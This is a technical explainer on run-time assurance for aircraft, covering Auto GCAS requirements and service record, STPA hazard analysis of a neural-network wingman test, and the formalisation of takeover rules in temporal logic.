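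The first requirement can't be for absolute certainty, since any system with authority over the controls has some chance of causing harm. Skoog asks for "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse". Faulty data are the clearest threat. If the inertial navigation system failed and gave a false attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues therefore list requirements to monitor the supporting subsystems and to forbid an automatic recovery while any of them has a failure.

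Other interlocks block the manoeuvre during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is too high. A sudden pull-up behind a tanker could endanger both aircraft, and one close to a stall could cause a loss of control. While any interlock applies, the pilot has no automatic protection.

Engineers disagree about how strict the requirements should be. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose requirements for light civil aircraft. They argue that an unusual speed, bank or pitch should not block a recovery, even if it lowers the chance of success. That makes sense when a crash is otherwise certain, because the attempt might still save the aircraft. The F-16's stricter rule also covers false alarms, when the aircraft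 is in no danger until the system acts.

Under the second requirement, the recovery must not activate during landings, when the pilot means to descend to the ground. The pilot must be able to turn the system off and choose a level of protection. The system must announce when a recovery starts and ends, and record every activation.

LeClair and colleagues count an activation as a nuisance, and so as interference rather than harm, only if the pilot doesn't then have to act to avoid another hazard. An unnecessary pull-up in empty sky is a nuisance, but the same pull-up beneath another aircraft in formation could cause a collision and would violate the first requirement.

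The requirements rank the pilot's mission above the pilot's life because the system protects nobody when it is off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to disable it. Suppose one design would prevent every ground collision if left on, but a fifth of pilots found it annoying and turned it off. Another design, which waited longer before intervening, missed 2 per cent of collisions, but every pilot left it on. If the danger is spread evenly among the pilots, the first design prevents 80 per cent of collisions and the second 98 per cent.

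Real emergencies are also rare. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. That is fewer than three accidents a year across the fleet. Most pilots would never need a rescue, so they would judge the system by how rarely it interfered with their normal flying.

### Why it waits until the last instant

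A monitor can't determine from an aircraft's motion whether a dive is deliberate. A pilot attacking a ground target and a pilot who has passed out may follow the same path for several seconds, until the conscious one pulls up. The developers therefore defined a recovery as nuisance-free if it starts after an alert pilot would already have acted. In the system's first save, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of a steep strafing run a split second before it would have hit the ground.

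The developers quantified the definition using time instead of distance. Time available is how much longer the recovery could be delayed before the aircraft would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. These results led to the rule that a recovery is nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available.

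A simplified calculation shows what this means in metres. Take an aircraft diving at an angle $\gamma$ with a constant speed $V$ and its wings level. If it pulls up at $n$ times the force of gravity, its path turns upward at the rate $g(n - \cos\gamma)/V$. Adding up the height lost until the path is level gives

$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}.$$

Each second of waiting costs a further $V \sin\gamma$. At 250 m/s (about 490 knots), with a 5 g pull-up over flat ground, the figures are:

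| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up (m) | Height lost in 1.5 s of waiting (m) | Greatest height for a nuisance-free takeover (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 6 | 33 | 39 |
| 30° | 210 | 188 | 397 |
| 60° | 750 | 325 | 1,075 |

A real recovery needs more height than the table gives, because the aircraft has to roll and the g-force takes time to build up. Even so, the table shows why no fixed altitude would work as a takeover threshold. A limit of 400 metres would suit the 30-degree dive, but it would come too late in the 60-degree dive and would interrupt all low flying.

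The third column also gives the maximum height available to absorb errors. Errors in position, the terrain map and the autopilot's flying must together fit within those 1.5 seconds, or 33 metres in the shallow dive. This explains why the first objective in Skoog's flight-test plan was to measure how much each source contributed to the total error.

Safety buffers use up the same allowance. Adding 30 metres to the terrain height would make the system act only 0.24 seconds earlier in the 30-degree dive, but 1.4 seconds earlier in the 5-degree dive, which is close to the whole allowance. Auto GCAS therefore lets the pilot choose between two settings. "Norm" has buffers adequate for most flying, while "min" shrinks them to avoid nuisance activations at low level but gives less protection.

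Testing so close to the ground is itself risky. Over smooth terrain, the plan was to simulate every run first and begin the flights with at least 4 seconds of reaction time. For runs that recreated accidents, the testers would then reduce this to 3 seconds, then 2, then a minimum of 1.5, stopping earlier if the crew reached its comfort limit.

A hard pull-up lets the system intervene late. In the 30-degree dive, a 2 g recovery would lose 801 metres instead of 210, so the system would have to act far earlier. LeClair and colleagues note that certified civil autopilots generally command less than 2 g. Their early flight-test data suggest that a choice of several escape paths can make up for much of the difference. Slower aircraft can turn tightly, so the designs for them in FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* have at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb and climbing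 turns to the left and right. Such a system can wait until the last available manoeuvre is about to become impossible.

### The record since 2014

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its Block 40 and 50 F-16s in September 2014. The F-35 followed in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA.

The latest official count, which Castrejon gives for the Air Force in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, is 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. Lockheed Martin gives the same figures and counts them as 12 saves, so one of the aircraft must have had two pilots aboard. In December 2026 the head of the company's Israeli branch repeated the figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения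 с землей*, 2026). Shapiro's article, written when the count stood at four, cited an Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. It has already saved more lives than forecast and is close to the forecast for aircraft.

There is less evidence on failures. Shapiro reports no failures in 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights, which ended in 2010. By the rule used earlier for flight hours, that supports a failure rate below about one in 560 recoveries, provided that real emergencies resemble the tests. The FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions of Auto GCAS, claims that no F-16 had flown into the ground in the more than eight years since installation. It cites no accident reports, and the claim can't cover F-16s that lack the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* more cautiously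 claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from such crashes.

Many older F-16s still fly without the system because their analogue flight controls would need new wiring and a special flight control computer to support it. Taiwan is the best-documented case. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's radio calls woke him. The student in Arizona had not responded to similar calls.

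A month later, Taiwan lost an F-16 on a night mission. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reported that the pilot had described a mission computer malfunction that left him unable to determine his altitude. Taiwanese officials used the loss to press for faster installation of Auto GCAS, work that FlightGlobal expected to last until 2028. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS could not have worked in that emergency, because it takes its data from the mission computer. A single failure can therefore leave the pilot without an altitude reading and Auto GCAS without data.

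### When the other object moves

AFRL reports that collisions between aircraft cause about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) applies the last-instant principle to these collisions, but it can't rely on a stored map because the other aircraft is moving and its pilot may change course during the escape.

Auto ACAS therefore needs a data link so the aircraft can exchange their positions, speeds and altitudes. The link has to be fast, because an aircraft flying at 250 m/s moves 25 metres in a tenth of a second. The aircraft also have to coordinate their escapes, because if two jets meet head-on and one turns left while the other turns right, both end up on the same side. Two aircraft with nine possible manoeuvres each have 81 combinations to choose from.

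Nuisance activations are also harder to avoid, because fighter pilots fly close to each other on purpose, in formation and in mock combat. The system has to allow this and still act if they misjudge it.

A maneuver to avoid the ground could cause a collision with another aircraft, and vice versa. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) combines protection against both. In Castrejon's article, Hobbs calls combining several safety systems one of the biggest challenges in the field.

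AFRL flight-tested Auto ICAS successfully in 2017, but could not put it into service because the data link used in the tests was unsuitable for operations. The laboratory still lacked a fast, encrypted replacement when it was preparing F-35 tests for the summer of 2022, and expected the same problem on that aircraft. Auto GCAS avoided this problem because everything it needs is on board.

### What carried over to spacecraft

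In her doctoral dissertation, *Elicitation and Formal Specification of Run Time Assurance Requirements for Aerospace Collision*, Hobbs (2020) began with Auto GCAS and looked for design elements that apply in both air and space. Her space application was a conceptual spacecraft that operates autonomously near other objects. Hobbs treated both systems as last-instant collision avoidance, so last-instant intervention was a shared element from the start.

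She also found the basic Simplex architecture, which has two controllers, a monitor and a switch, too narrow. Her generalised version adds human interaction, system faults and safety interlocks. On the F-16, the pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one or turn the system off. A failure in a supporting subsystem blocks the recovery until the fault clears. Safety interlocks also block it during refuelling and landing, even when there is no fault.

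These additions come mostly from the first two requirements, which concern when the system must not intervene. Much of the third is specific to aircraft, because a spacecraft has no terrain below it and no wings to level. Hobbs drew the limits that a spacecraft must respect from published guidance constraints and a structured hazard assessment.

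## How are the safety requirements found?

The developers of Auto GCAS learned much of what it must and must not do from decades of flight tests, but most RTA projects need requirements before anything flies. Engineers can look to five sources: earlier systems, operating rules and published limits, the people involved, structured hazard analysis, and the attempt to write the requirements in a formal language. Hobbs treated formalisation as a separate source in her work on the conceptual spacecraft.

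The wingman analysis by Hobbs and colleagues draws on all five. In its hypothetical flight test, nicknamed "Have Leash", an RTA filter has to keep a wingman flown by a neural network clear of the lead aircraft and inside a geofence, a map boundary it must not cross.

### Five sources

The quickest way to find safety requirements is to borrow them from earlier systems. Hobbs and colleagues based three of their six hazards on studies of piloted aircraft flying with unmanned ones, and a fourth, an excessively aggressive manoeuvre, on the "do no harm" requirement of Auto GCAS. But borrowed requirements are limited to what the earlier system was meant to do. Auto GCAS is meant to save aircraft, so its requirements don't cover collecting data, which is the purpose of a test flight. A crew that loses the data has to take the same risks again. The last two hazards, losing recorded data and not carrying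 out the planned operations, therefore had to be new.

Operating rules and published limits often supply numbers for the requirements. The geofence comes from the airspace over Edwards Air Force Base. The test aircraft, either the X-62 VISTA or a Learjet, has limits on speed, load factor, angle of attack and other quantities. But those limits are meant to leave a safety pilot room to recover the aircraft, and they don't specify how close it may come to another aircraft.

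Interviews with stakeholders contributed to a list of 14 situations that could cause one of the hazards. These situations include a loss of GPS, a wingman that manoeuvres in a way the lead does not expect, and a pilot who passes out. People tend to name what they have experienced or heard about, so interviews are likely to be weakest on a component that nobody has flown with before.

Writing a requirement formally exposes gaps in it, and Have Leash contains two good examples. Hobbs and colleagues defined four soft safety constraints, which are conditions that the network should learn to respect but that the RTA filter doesn't enforce. One asks the wingman to stay at or below the lead's altitude when the horizontal distance is under 500 feet. The formula demands that the lead be strictly higher, so two aircraft at exactly the same altitude satisfy the sentence and violate the formula. Another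 constraint asks the wingman to close at less than 10 feet per second when it is between 100 and 300 feet away. Its formula gives the relative horizontal speed of the two aircraft,

$$\sqrt{(\dot{E}_L - \dot{E}_W)^2 + (\dot{N}_L - \dot{N}_W)^2},$$

where $E$ and $N$ are the east and north positions of the lead ($L$) and the wingman ($W$), but it omits the limit. An analysis tool would reject it, because an expression without a comparison is neither true nor false. Adding "< 10" would still not reproduce the sentence, since it would also forbid the wingman to move away faster than 10 feet per second.

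The exercise scales to a real system. Slides entitled *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* report that 90 per cent of the Auto GCAS requirements fitted formal sentence patterns, some of them developed by AFRL and the avionics company Rockwell Collins. This figure does not measure how many errors the work exposed. Formalising also starts from an existing requirement, so it is a poor way to discover dangers that nobody has written down. Hazard analysis is used to find those.

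### From a loss to a requirement

Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on an accident model called STAMP (Systems Theoretic Accident Models and Processes). In this model, accidents can result from broken parts or from unsafe interactions between parts that all work. Leveson and Thomas (2018) teach the method in the *STPA Handbook*. The steps below show how one unsafe command from Have Leash leads to a requirement.

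1. The analysts list the losses that the stakeholders will not accept. Have Leash has five: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft or its destruction, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals.
2. They identify the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. The hazard here is that an aircraft violates the minimum separation from other aircraft or terrain. Not every such violation ends in a collision, but the designers can control separation and can't control luck.
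3. They turn each hazard round to get a safety constraint: the aircraft shall keep the minimum separation.
4. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and who receives which feedback. On the wingman, the RTA filter sends its pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to a control selector. The selector passes on either these commands or the safety pilot's.
5. They take each command in the diagram and look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. The result is a list of unsafe control actions. In this one, the RTA filter provides a command that violates safe separation.
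6. They work out causal scenarios, which explain how the unsafe control action could come about. In one scenario, the aircraft is flying at an angle of attack outside the range for which engineers designed the filter.
7. They write a requirement that rules the scenario out. The RTA filter must provide collision avoidance and geofencing over the whole range of flight conditions that the aircraft's envelope monitor allows.

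The envelope monitor is a separate safety system that returns control to the pilot when the aircraft exceeds its test limits. Suppose the filter's model of the aircraft is accurate up to an angle of attack of 12 degrees, but the envelope monitor doesn't act until 15. Between 12 and 15 degrees, the filter calculates its commands from an inaccurate model, and the envelope monitor does not intervene. The new requirement closes this gap, which exists even though no part has failed.

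The Have Leash tables list eight other scenarios for the same unsafe control action. In one, the filter sends a speed in feet per second to a selector that uses knots, so a command of 500 feet per second (about 296 knots) would become a command to fly at 500 knots.

Step 5 is the core of the method. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action, which the earlier follower example illustrates. The follower closes on its leader at 20 m/s, must stay at least 30 metres away and must start braking at 130 metres.

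| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The RTA system doesn't brake at all |
| Provided | The RTA system brakes hard with another aircraft close behind |
| Wrong time or order | Braking starts at 110 metres, so the follower ends up 10 metres from the leader |
| Wrong duration | Braking stops after 5 seconds, with the follower still closing at 10 m/s |

The handbook requires each entry to state the context that makes the command unsafe, not its outcome. The Have Leash entry breaks this rule because "a command that violates safe separation" describes an outcome. A version that states the context would be "The RTA filter passes on a command to accelerate when the wingman is 130 metres behind the lead and closing at 20 m/s." Engineers could go directly from that wording to calculating a takeover threshold.

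STPA doesn't calculate the numbers in the requirements. The handbook's constraints contain gaps such as "within TBD [to be determined] seconds after touchdown", and Hobbs and colleagues leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to the design stage. These numbers must come from models of the vehicle and from experiments, such as the one in which pilots flew towards the ground until they felt uncomfortable.

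### What the Have Leash analysis produced

Have Leash has three layers of protection. The RTA filter handles separation from the lead and the geofence. The envelope monitor watches the aircraft's own state. A safety pilot watches everything and can take control at any time. Hobbs and colleagues regard all three as forms of run-time assurance, though the pilot is the only one whose behaviour engineers can't predict exactly.

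The analysis covered only the period between switching the network on and switching it off, in daylight and good weather, at altitudes that rule out hitting the ground. Early tests could replace the lead aircraft with a simulated one, so that a mistake would not cause a real collision.

The published lists and tables contain 5 accidents (the study's word for losses), 6 hazards, 14 common causes, 69 unsafe control actions, 85 scenarios and 86 numbered requirements. These totals come from counting the entries, with repeated unsafe control actions counted once. Of the requirements, 42 concern the position reports and voice messages that the wingman receives from the lead, and another 41 fall under the six links between the network, the filter, the envelope monitor, the safety pilot and the aircraft's controls.

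| Link | Requirements | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Network to RTA filter | 5 | Train the network with penalties for breaking soft constraints and envelope limits, or with RTA active; output a default value after a fault |
| RTA filter to control selector | 16 | Protect over the whole permitted envelope; keep the filter's own manoeuvres inside it; alert the pilot if no safe command exists |
| Control selector to aircraft | 9 | Give control to the safety pilot after a selector fault or if the filter sends nothing |
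| Safety pilot to control selector | 5 | Keep the lead in sight; end the test if distracted; learn the limits before the flight |
| Envelope monitor to control selector | 4 | Give control to the safety pilot if the monitor has a fault |
| Envelope monitor to safety pilot | 2 | Report correctly whether the monitor is engaged |

The filter's manoeuvres are required to stay inside the envelope because the two automatic systems could otherwise conflict. If the filter turned too hard to avoid the lead, the envelope monitor would switch it off and hand control to the pilot in the middle of the escape. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how large a buffer the filter needs to make this rare.

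Several requirements in the table end with the safety pilot taking control. This is reasonable for a test flight, but the list of common causes includes a pilot who loses consciousness under high g-forces. Under the matching requirement, pilots assess their health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect they are impaired. Neither measure would have helped the F-16 student over Arizona, who passed out within seconds. The second crew member on the wingman might be able to take over. An operational wingman with nobody on board would have to handle all these cases automatically, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only part of what an operational system would require.

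Drawing and checking the control structure also changed the design. The team realised that the crew would have to enter new geofence boundaries during the flight as conditions on the range changed. A boundary entered too close to the aircraft could make a violation unavoidable. After some debate, the team put a check for this in the crew's interface, to warn the pilot before the new boundary reaches the filter.

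### How STPA differs from failure-based methods

Older methods of hazard analysis concentrate on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part can fail and trace the consequences upwards. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it.

Unlike STPA, both methods can yield probabilities. If protection is lost only when two independent sensors fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability of losing it is $10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$ per hour. Civil safety assessments under the guideline ARP4761 use such figures. Leveson and Thomas object that software errors and human decisions don't occur at random with a known rate, so multiplying probabilities is misleading for systems that depend on software or human decisions.

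The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows that an analysis of failures can miss a safety requirement. According to Leveson and Thomas, the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, as engineers had expected. The software took the signal to mean that the lander had touched down and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, the legs and the computer had all worked as specified. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, says the missing requirement was that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing indication. He blames the omission on a safety assessment that relied on fault trees and a variant of FMEA.

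An accident in Moscow in 2012 is closer to run-time assurance, because it involved an interlock. Aircraft use thrust reversers to slow down after landing, and an interlock keeps them from deploying in flight. Leveson and Thomas describe how a Tupolev touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches sensing weight on its wheels did not activate, so the interlock kept the reversers shut. The pilots expected reverse thrust and increased engine power, which accelerated the aircraft towards a highway embankment. An FMEA of the switches would have looked for broken ones, and these were not broken.

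According to a slide published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, FMEA finds failures, including ones that endanger nobody, fault trees find failures that cause accidents, and STPA finds those as well as accidents that happen without a failure. This division is slightly too strict, because an analyst can also put a cause that isn't a failure, such as "units do not match", into a fault tree. However, the analyst has to think of it first, whereas STPA directs attention to every message between two components.

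*Specifying safety monitors for autonomous systems*, by French roboticists, proposes using model checking and a restricted form of natural language to strengthen the search for monitor requirements. Model checking would complement STPA. Suppose that STPA has led to the rule "start braking at 130 metres", and that a model of the follower allows closing speeds of up to 30 m/s. A model checker would search the possible behaviours and find one that breaks the 30-metre limit, because braking from 30 m/s takes 225 metres. The engineers would learn that the rule has to depend on speed. But the search covers only what the model contains, so someone still has to think of including the other aircraft close behind.

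### Is the list ever complete?

No method can prove that every requirement has been found. Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", which is right in a narrow sense, because a command is either sent or not, and if it is sent, the fault can lie in the command itself, its timing or its duration. The proof doesn't cover the contexts in which a command is unsafe.

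One of their examples shows the difference. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled all the rental cars on board, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. "Disabling the car when this is unsafe" belongs to the second kind in the table, but an analyst who had never thought of ferries would have left out that context.

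Comparisons with older methods offer some evidence for STPA. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the scenarios the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. But they developed and teach the method, and their handbook deliberately leaves out references, pointing instead to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for some of the comparisons. The claim about cost also fits poorly with Have Leash, whose tables Hobbs and colleagues described as work in progress in a multi-year effort.

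Even if the claim is accurate, it shows only that STPA is good at finding what fault trees and FMEA can find. It doesn't measure what all the methods miss. Leveson and Thomas also mention a better test, in which analysts studied systems that had already had an accident but weren't told about the accident. In some of these cases, only STPA found the cause. This test is better because the cause was known independently of the methods, but the handbook doesn't give the number of cases or how often STPA missed the cause.

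The best reply to the objection is that a structured list lets other people find the gaps. The wingman's control structure has 17 signals, and pairing each with the four kinds of unsafe control action gives 68 combinations. A reviewer can go through them and ask why one has no entry, which is impossible with a brainstormed list.

The Have Leash tables show that this works, but they cover only 7 of the 17 signals in full, and one of the nine links between the wingman, the lead, the ground station and other aircraft. The pilot's signal for switching the RTA filter on and off has no table of its own. The tables include unsafe, missing and late filter commands, but none that are too early or unnecessary. Yet the summary of the results includes the requirement that the RTA "shall only activate when necessary". Experience with Auto GCAS suggests that this is one of the most important requirements,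 but no unsafe control action, scenario or number supports it here.

Thomas's 2025 method extends the structure to the scenarios. He divides them into four classes according to where in the control loop things go wrong:

- The controller receives correct information and still gives an unsafe command.
- The controller receives wrong information, or none.
- The controller gives a safe command, but it doesn't arrive properly.
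- A safe command arrives, but the vehicle doesn't respond as it should.

Thomas reports that in trials on real projects this scheme often caught previously unknown flaws, though its additional rules take longer to teach. Applying the scheme to the Have Leash tables reveals another gap. The tables contain many scenarios of the first three kinds but almost none of the fourth, apart from flight through the lead's jet wash. Icing is one of the 14 common causes, for instance, but no numbered requirement deals with a wingman that receives the right command and responds too slowly because of ice.

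A complete grid can still contain wrong entries. Ten of the requirements for the lead's position report call for an implausible value to be reported as an "invalid orientation rate", even when the value is an airspeed or the amount of fuel left. The phrase is correct in the requirement on orientation rates, and someone evidently copied it into the others. A wingman that followed these requirements literally would treat the orientation rate as invalid when the implausible value was a different one.

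The list also depends on assumptions about the world outside the diagram. *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, addresses this. Poh applies STPA to air traffic management for small aircraft flying over cities, before anyone has decided which part of the system should prevent collisions, and uses the results to compare the options. One example is the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in which a crew received conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller and the onboard collision warning system. Poh then identifies the assumptions behind each design decision and derives requirements for keeping them valid in operation.

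Under Have Leash's plan for unforeseen conditions, the human pilots take control and end the test. This assumes that the lead pilot, the wingman's pilot or the ground crew will notice that conditions have changed. Have Leash would benefit if its analysts followed Poh and made this assumption a separate requirement that states who watches for which changes and what happens if nobody reports one.

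## How is a requirement in English turned into a formal one?

Hazard analysis produces requirements in English, which engineers then have to make precise enough for software to check. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, publishes an aerospace company's requirements for a ground collision avoidance system. The first asks the system to provide "timely pilot alerts". That phrase leaves four questions open:

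- What condition makes an alert due?
- How soon after that must the alert start?
- How long must it last?
- What ends it, or returns control to the pilot after an automatic recovery?

More detailed requirements in the same list answer the first question. An advisory is due when the predicted impact is 15 seconds away or less, and a warning at 10 seconds. But the list gives no figure for the deadline, only a "defined" latency, and control returns to the pilot "when safe". One requirement also appears to have an inequality the wrong way round. Read literally, it requires a warning when the vertical clearance is 150 feet or more, so a path that clears a ridge by 5,000 feet would trigger one and a path that clears it by 100 feet would not. Umer refers to a separate design description for some details, and that document may settle some of these points.

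Such wording is not unusual. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) requires the collision avoidance system on an unmanned aircraft to command an "appropriate" manoeuvre and to send alerts "in real-time".

Engineers can formalise a requirement by giving its words a measurable meaning. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), researchers agree that a recovery should be "timely and aggressive". The paper defines "aggressive" as using the largest command the aircraft allows, and "timely" as starting so that the aircraft's closest approach to the ground is exactly on the edge of a predefined keep-out zone. If the aircraft stays further from the ground than that, the recovery started too early.

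### Statements about time

Ordinary logic uses "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" to combine statements about a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators that relate one moment to others. Its best-known form, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a system's behaviour as a sequence of states, such as one state for each sensor sample. Computer scientists introduced it to specify programs, as Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) recount in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, and roboticists later adopted it. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 181 papers and found that 90 used temporal logic to state the properties a robot should have.

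Four operators are enough for the follower's rules:

- *Always*, $\Box p$: $p$ holds now and at every later sample.
- *Eventually within a limit*, $\Diamond_{[0,k]}\, p$: $p$ holds now or at one of the next $k$ samples.
- *Previously*, $\ominus p$: $p$ held at the previous sample. With a number, $\ominus^4 p$ means that $p$ held four samples ago. Both are false if the record doesn't go back that far.
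- *Since*, $p \,\mathcal{S}\, q$: $q$ held at some sample up to now, and $p$ has held at every sample after that one.

For example, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, formalise a rule that a NASA unmanned aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command:

$$\Box\big(\text{takeoff command} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,40]}\ \text{altitude} \geq 600\big).$$

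The arrow means "if … then", and its direction determines whether a formula restricts an action or requires it. Umer's list says that an automatic recovery "shall only be initiated if" impact is at most 8 seconds away, the pilot has been inactive for at least 2 seconds and several other conditions hold. In symbols, this is $\Box(\text{recovery} \rightarrow \text{conditions})$. A system that never starts a recovery satisfies this formula, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. To require the system to act, the list would also need a formula with the arrow reversed and a deadline added.

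### The takeover rule in two forms

The follower's takeover threshold, 150.5 metres at a closing speed of 20 m/s, allows half a second between the gap falling below it and the start of braking. In English, the requirement is: "When the gap falls below the takeover threshold, the backup controller shall be in command within 0.5 seconds." "In command" has to mean that the follower is already braking, because the half-second includes the time to move the control surfaces.

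The follower measures the gap every 0.1 seconds. If it crosses the threshold just after a sample, almost 0.1 seconds pass before the next sample shows it. That leaves 0.4 seconds, or four more samples. Let $c$ mean that the gap is below the threshold at a given sample, and $b$ that the backup controller is in command. The requirement becomes

$$\Box\big(c \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,4]}\, b\big).$$

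An engineer who divided 0.5 by 0.1 would write 5 instead of 4. Braking could then start 0.6 seconds after the crossing. If the primary controller accelerated fully until then, the follower would come within 25.8 metres of the leader and break the 30-metre limit.

This formula refers to the future, which a monitor can't observe. When $c$ holds and $b$ doesn't, the monitor has no verdict yet and must keep track of the open obligation. The past-time version of the rule checks at each sample whether a deadline has just expired:

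$$\Box\big(\ominus^4 c \rightarrow (b \lor \ominus b \lor \ominus^2 b \lor \ominus^3 b \lor \ominus^4 b)\big).$$

The past-time formula means that if the gap was below the threshold four samples ago, the backup controller has been in command at some sample from then until now. (The symbol $\lor$ means "or".) Over an endless flight, both formulas reject the same behaviour. They differ only when a recording stops partway through the four samples. The future-time formula is then undecided, while the past-time formula shows no violation so far.

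Monitors tend to use past-time logic because its formulas can be evaluated from data already received. Here the computer only has to store the last four values of $c$ and $b$. A "since" formula takes even less memory. To evaluate $p \,\mathcal{S}\, q$, the computer checks whether $q$ holds now, or whether $p$ holds now and the formula held at the previous sample. It therefore only has to store one bit, the formula's previous value, however long the flight is.

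Neither version gives an early warning, because a takeover isn't late until its deadline has passed. The formula tests whether the RTA system takes over on time, while the calculation of $c$, which uses the gap and the closing speed, protects the follower.

### How a deadline goes missing

A plausible mistranslation, $\Box(c \rightarrow \Diamond b)$, leaves out the limit. It means "whenever the gap is below the threshold, the backup controller eventually takes command". The error is visible in the following states, where the primary controller accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout and the backup controller takes over after five seconds.

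| Time since the crossing (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Below threshold ($c$) | Backup in command ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148.5 | 20.2 | yes | no |
| 0.5 | 140.3 | 21.0 | yes | no |
| 3.0 | 81.5 | 26.0 | yes | no |
| 5.0 | 25.5 | 30.0 | yes | yes |

At 5 seconds the follower has already broken the 30-metre limit, and even with full braking it hits the leader at about 28 m/s. These states violate the correct formula at 0.5 seconds, but they satisfy the formula without a time limit because the backup controller eventually takes command.

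A monitor for the faulty formula could never raise an alarm. As Schirmer and colleagues point out, a later state can always satisfy an "eventually" that has no time limit, so no finite record can show that it was violated.

### Rules for keeping and returning control

The takeover formula doesn't require the backup controller to stay in command. One that braked for a single sample in every five would satisfy it. The follower therefore needs a release rule, for example that the backup controller stays in command until the gap is at least 60 metres and the follower is no longer closing. Let $r$ stand for that release condition, and let $s$ mark the sample at which a takeover starts, when $b$ holds but didn't hold at the previous sample. With $\lnot$ for "not", the rule is

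$$\Box\big((\lnot r \,\mathcal{S}\, s) \rightarrow b\big).$$

If a takeover has started and the release condition hasn't held since, the backup controller must be in command.

The formula $\Box(s \rightarrow b \,\mathcal{U}\, r)$, which uses the future-time operator "until", is too strong, though it would seem more natural. In everyday English, "wait here until I call you" doesn't guarantee a call, but in LTL, "$b$ until $r$" also requires $r$ to happen eventually. If the leader keeps slowing down, so that the gap never opens to 60 metres, the backup controller correctly stays in command, yet this behaviour violates the formula.

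The "since" rule only permits a handover, so a backup controller that never gave up control would satisfy it. To enforce "hand back when safe", the engineers need another formula with a deadline, such as $\Box(b \land r \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,10]} \lnot b)$, where $\land$ means "and". This formula requires the backup controller to give up control within a second of the release condition being met.

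The engineers also need a rule against nuisance activations. "Take over only when necessary" might become $\Box(s \rightarrow c)$, which allows a takeover to start ($s$) only while the gap is below the threshold ($c$). This rule can conflict with the takeover rule. Suppose that noise in the distance sensor makes $c$ true for a single sample and that switching takes one sample. The takeover rule then requires the backup controller to be in command within four samples, but the nuisance rule forbids it to start because $c$ is false again. This conflict could go unnoticed in the English sentences. The engineers have to resolve it, perhaps by allowing a takeover if $c$ held at any of the last four samples.

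### Four languages for writing the rules

Few engineers write such formulas by hand. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) generates them from a restricted form of English called FRETISH. The takeover rule might be written as a FRETISH sentence with six fields: "In formation_mode, when gap_below_threshold, the RTA_system shall within 4 ticks satisfy backup_in_command."

| Field | In the example | What it specifies |
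|---|---|---|
| Scope | In formation_mode | The modes in which the rule applies |
| Condition | when gap_below_threshold | What triggers the obligation |
| Component | the RTA_system | Which part must comply |
| Shall | shall | That compliance is mandatory |
| Timing | within 4 ticks | When the response must happen |
| Response | satisfy backup_in_command | What must be true |

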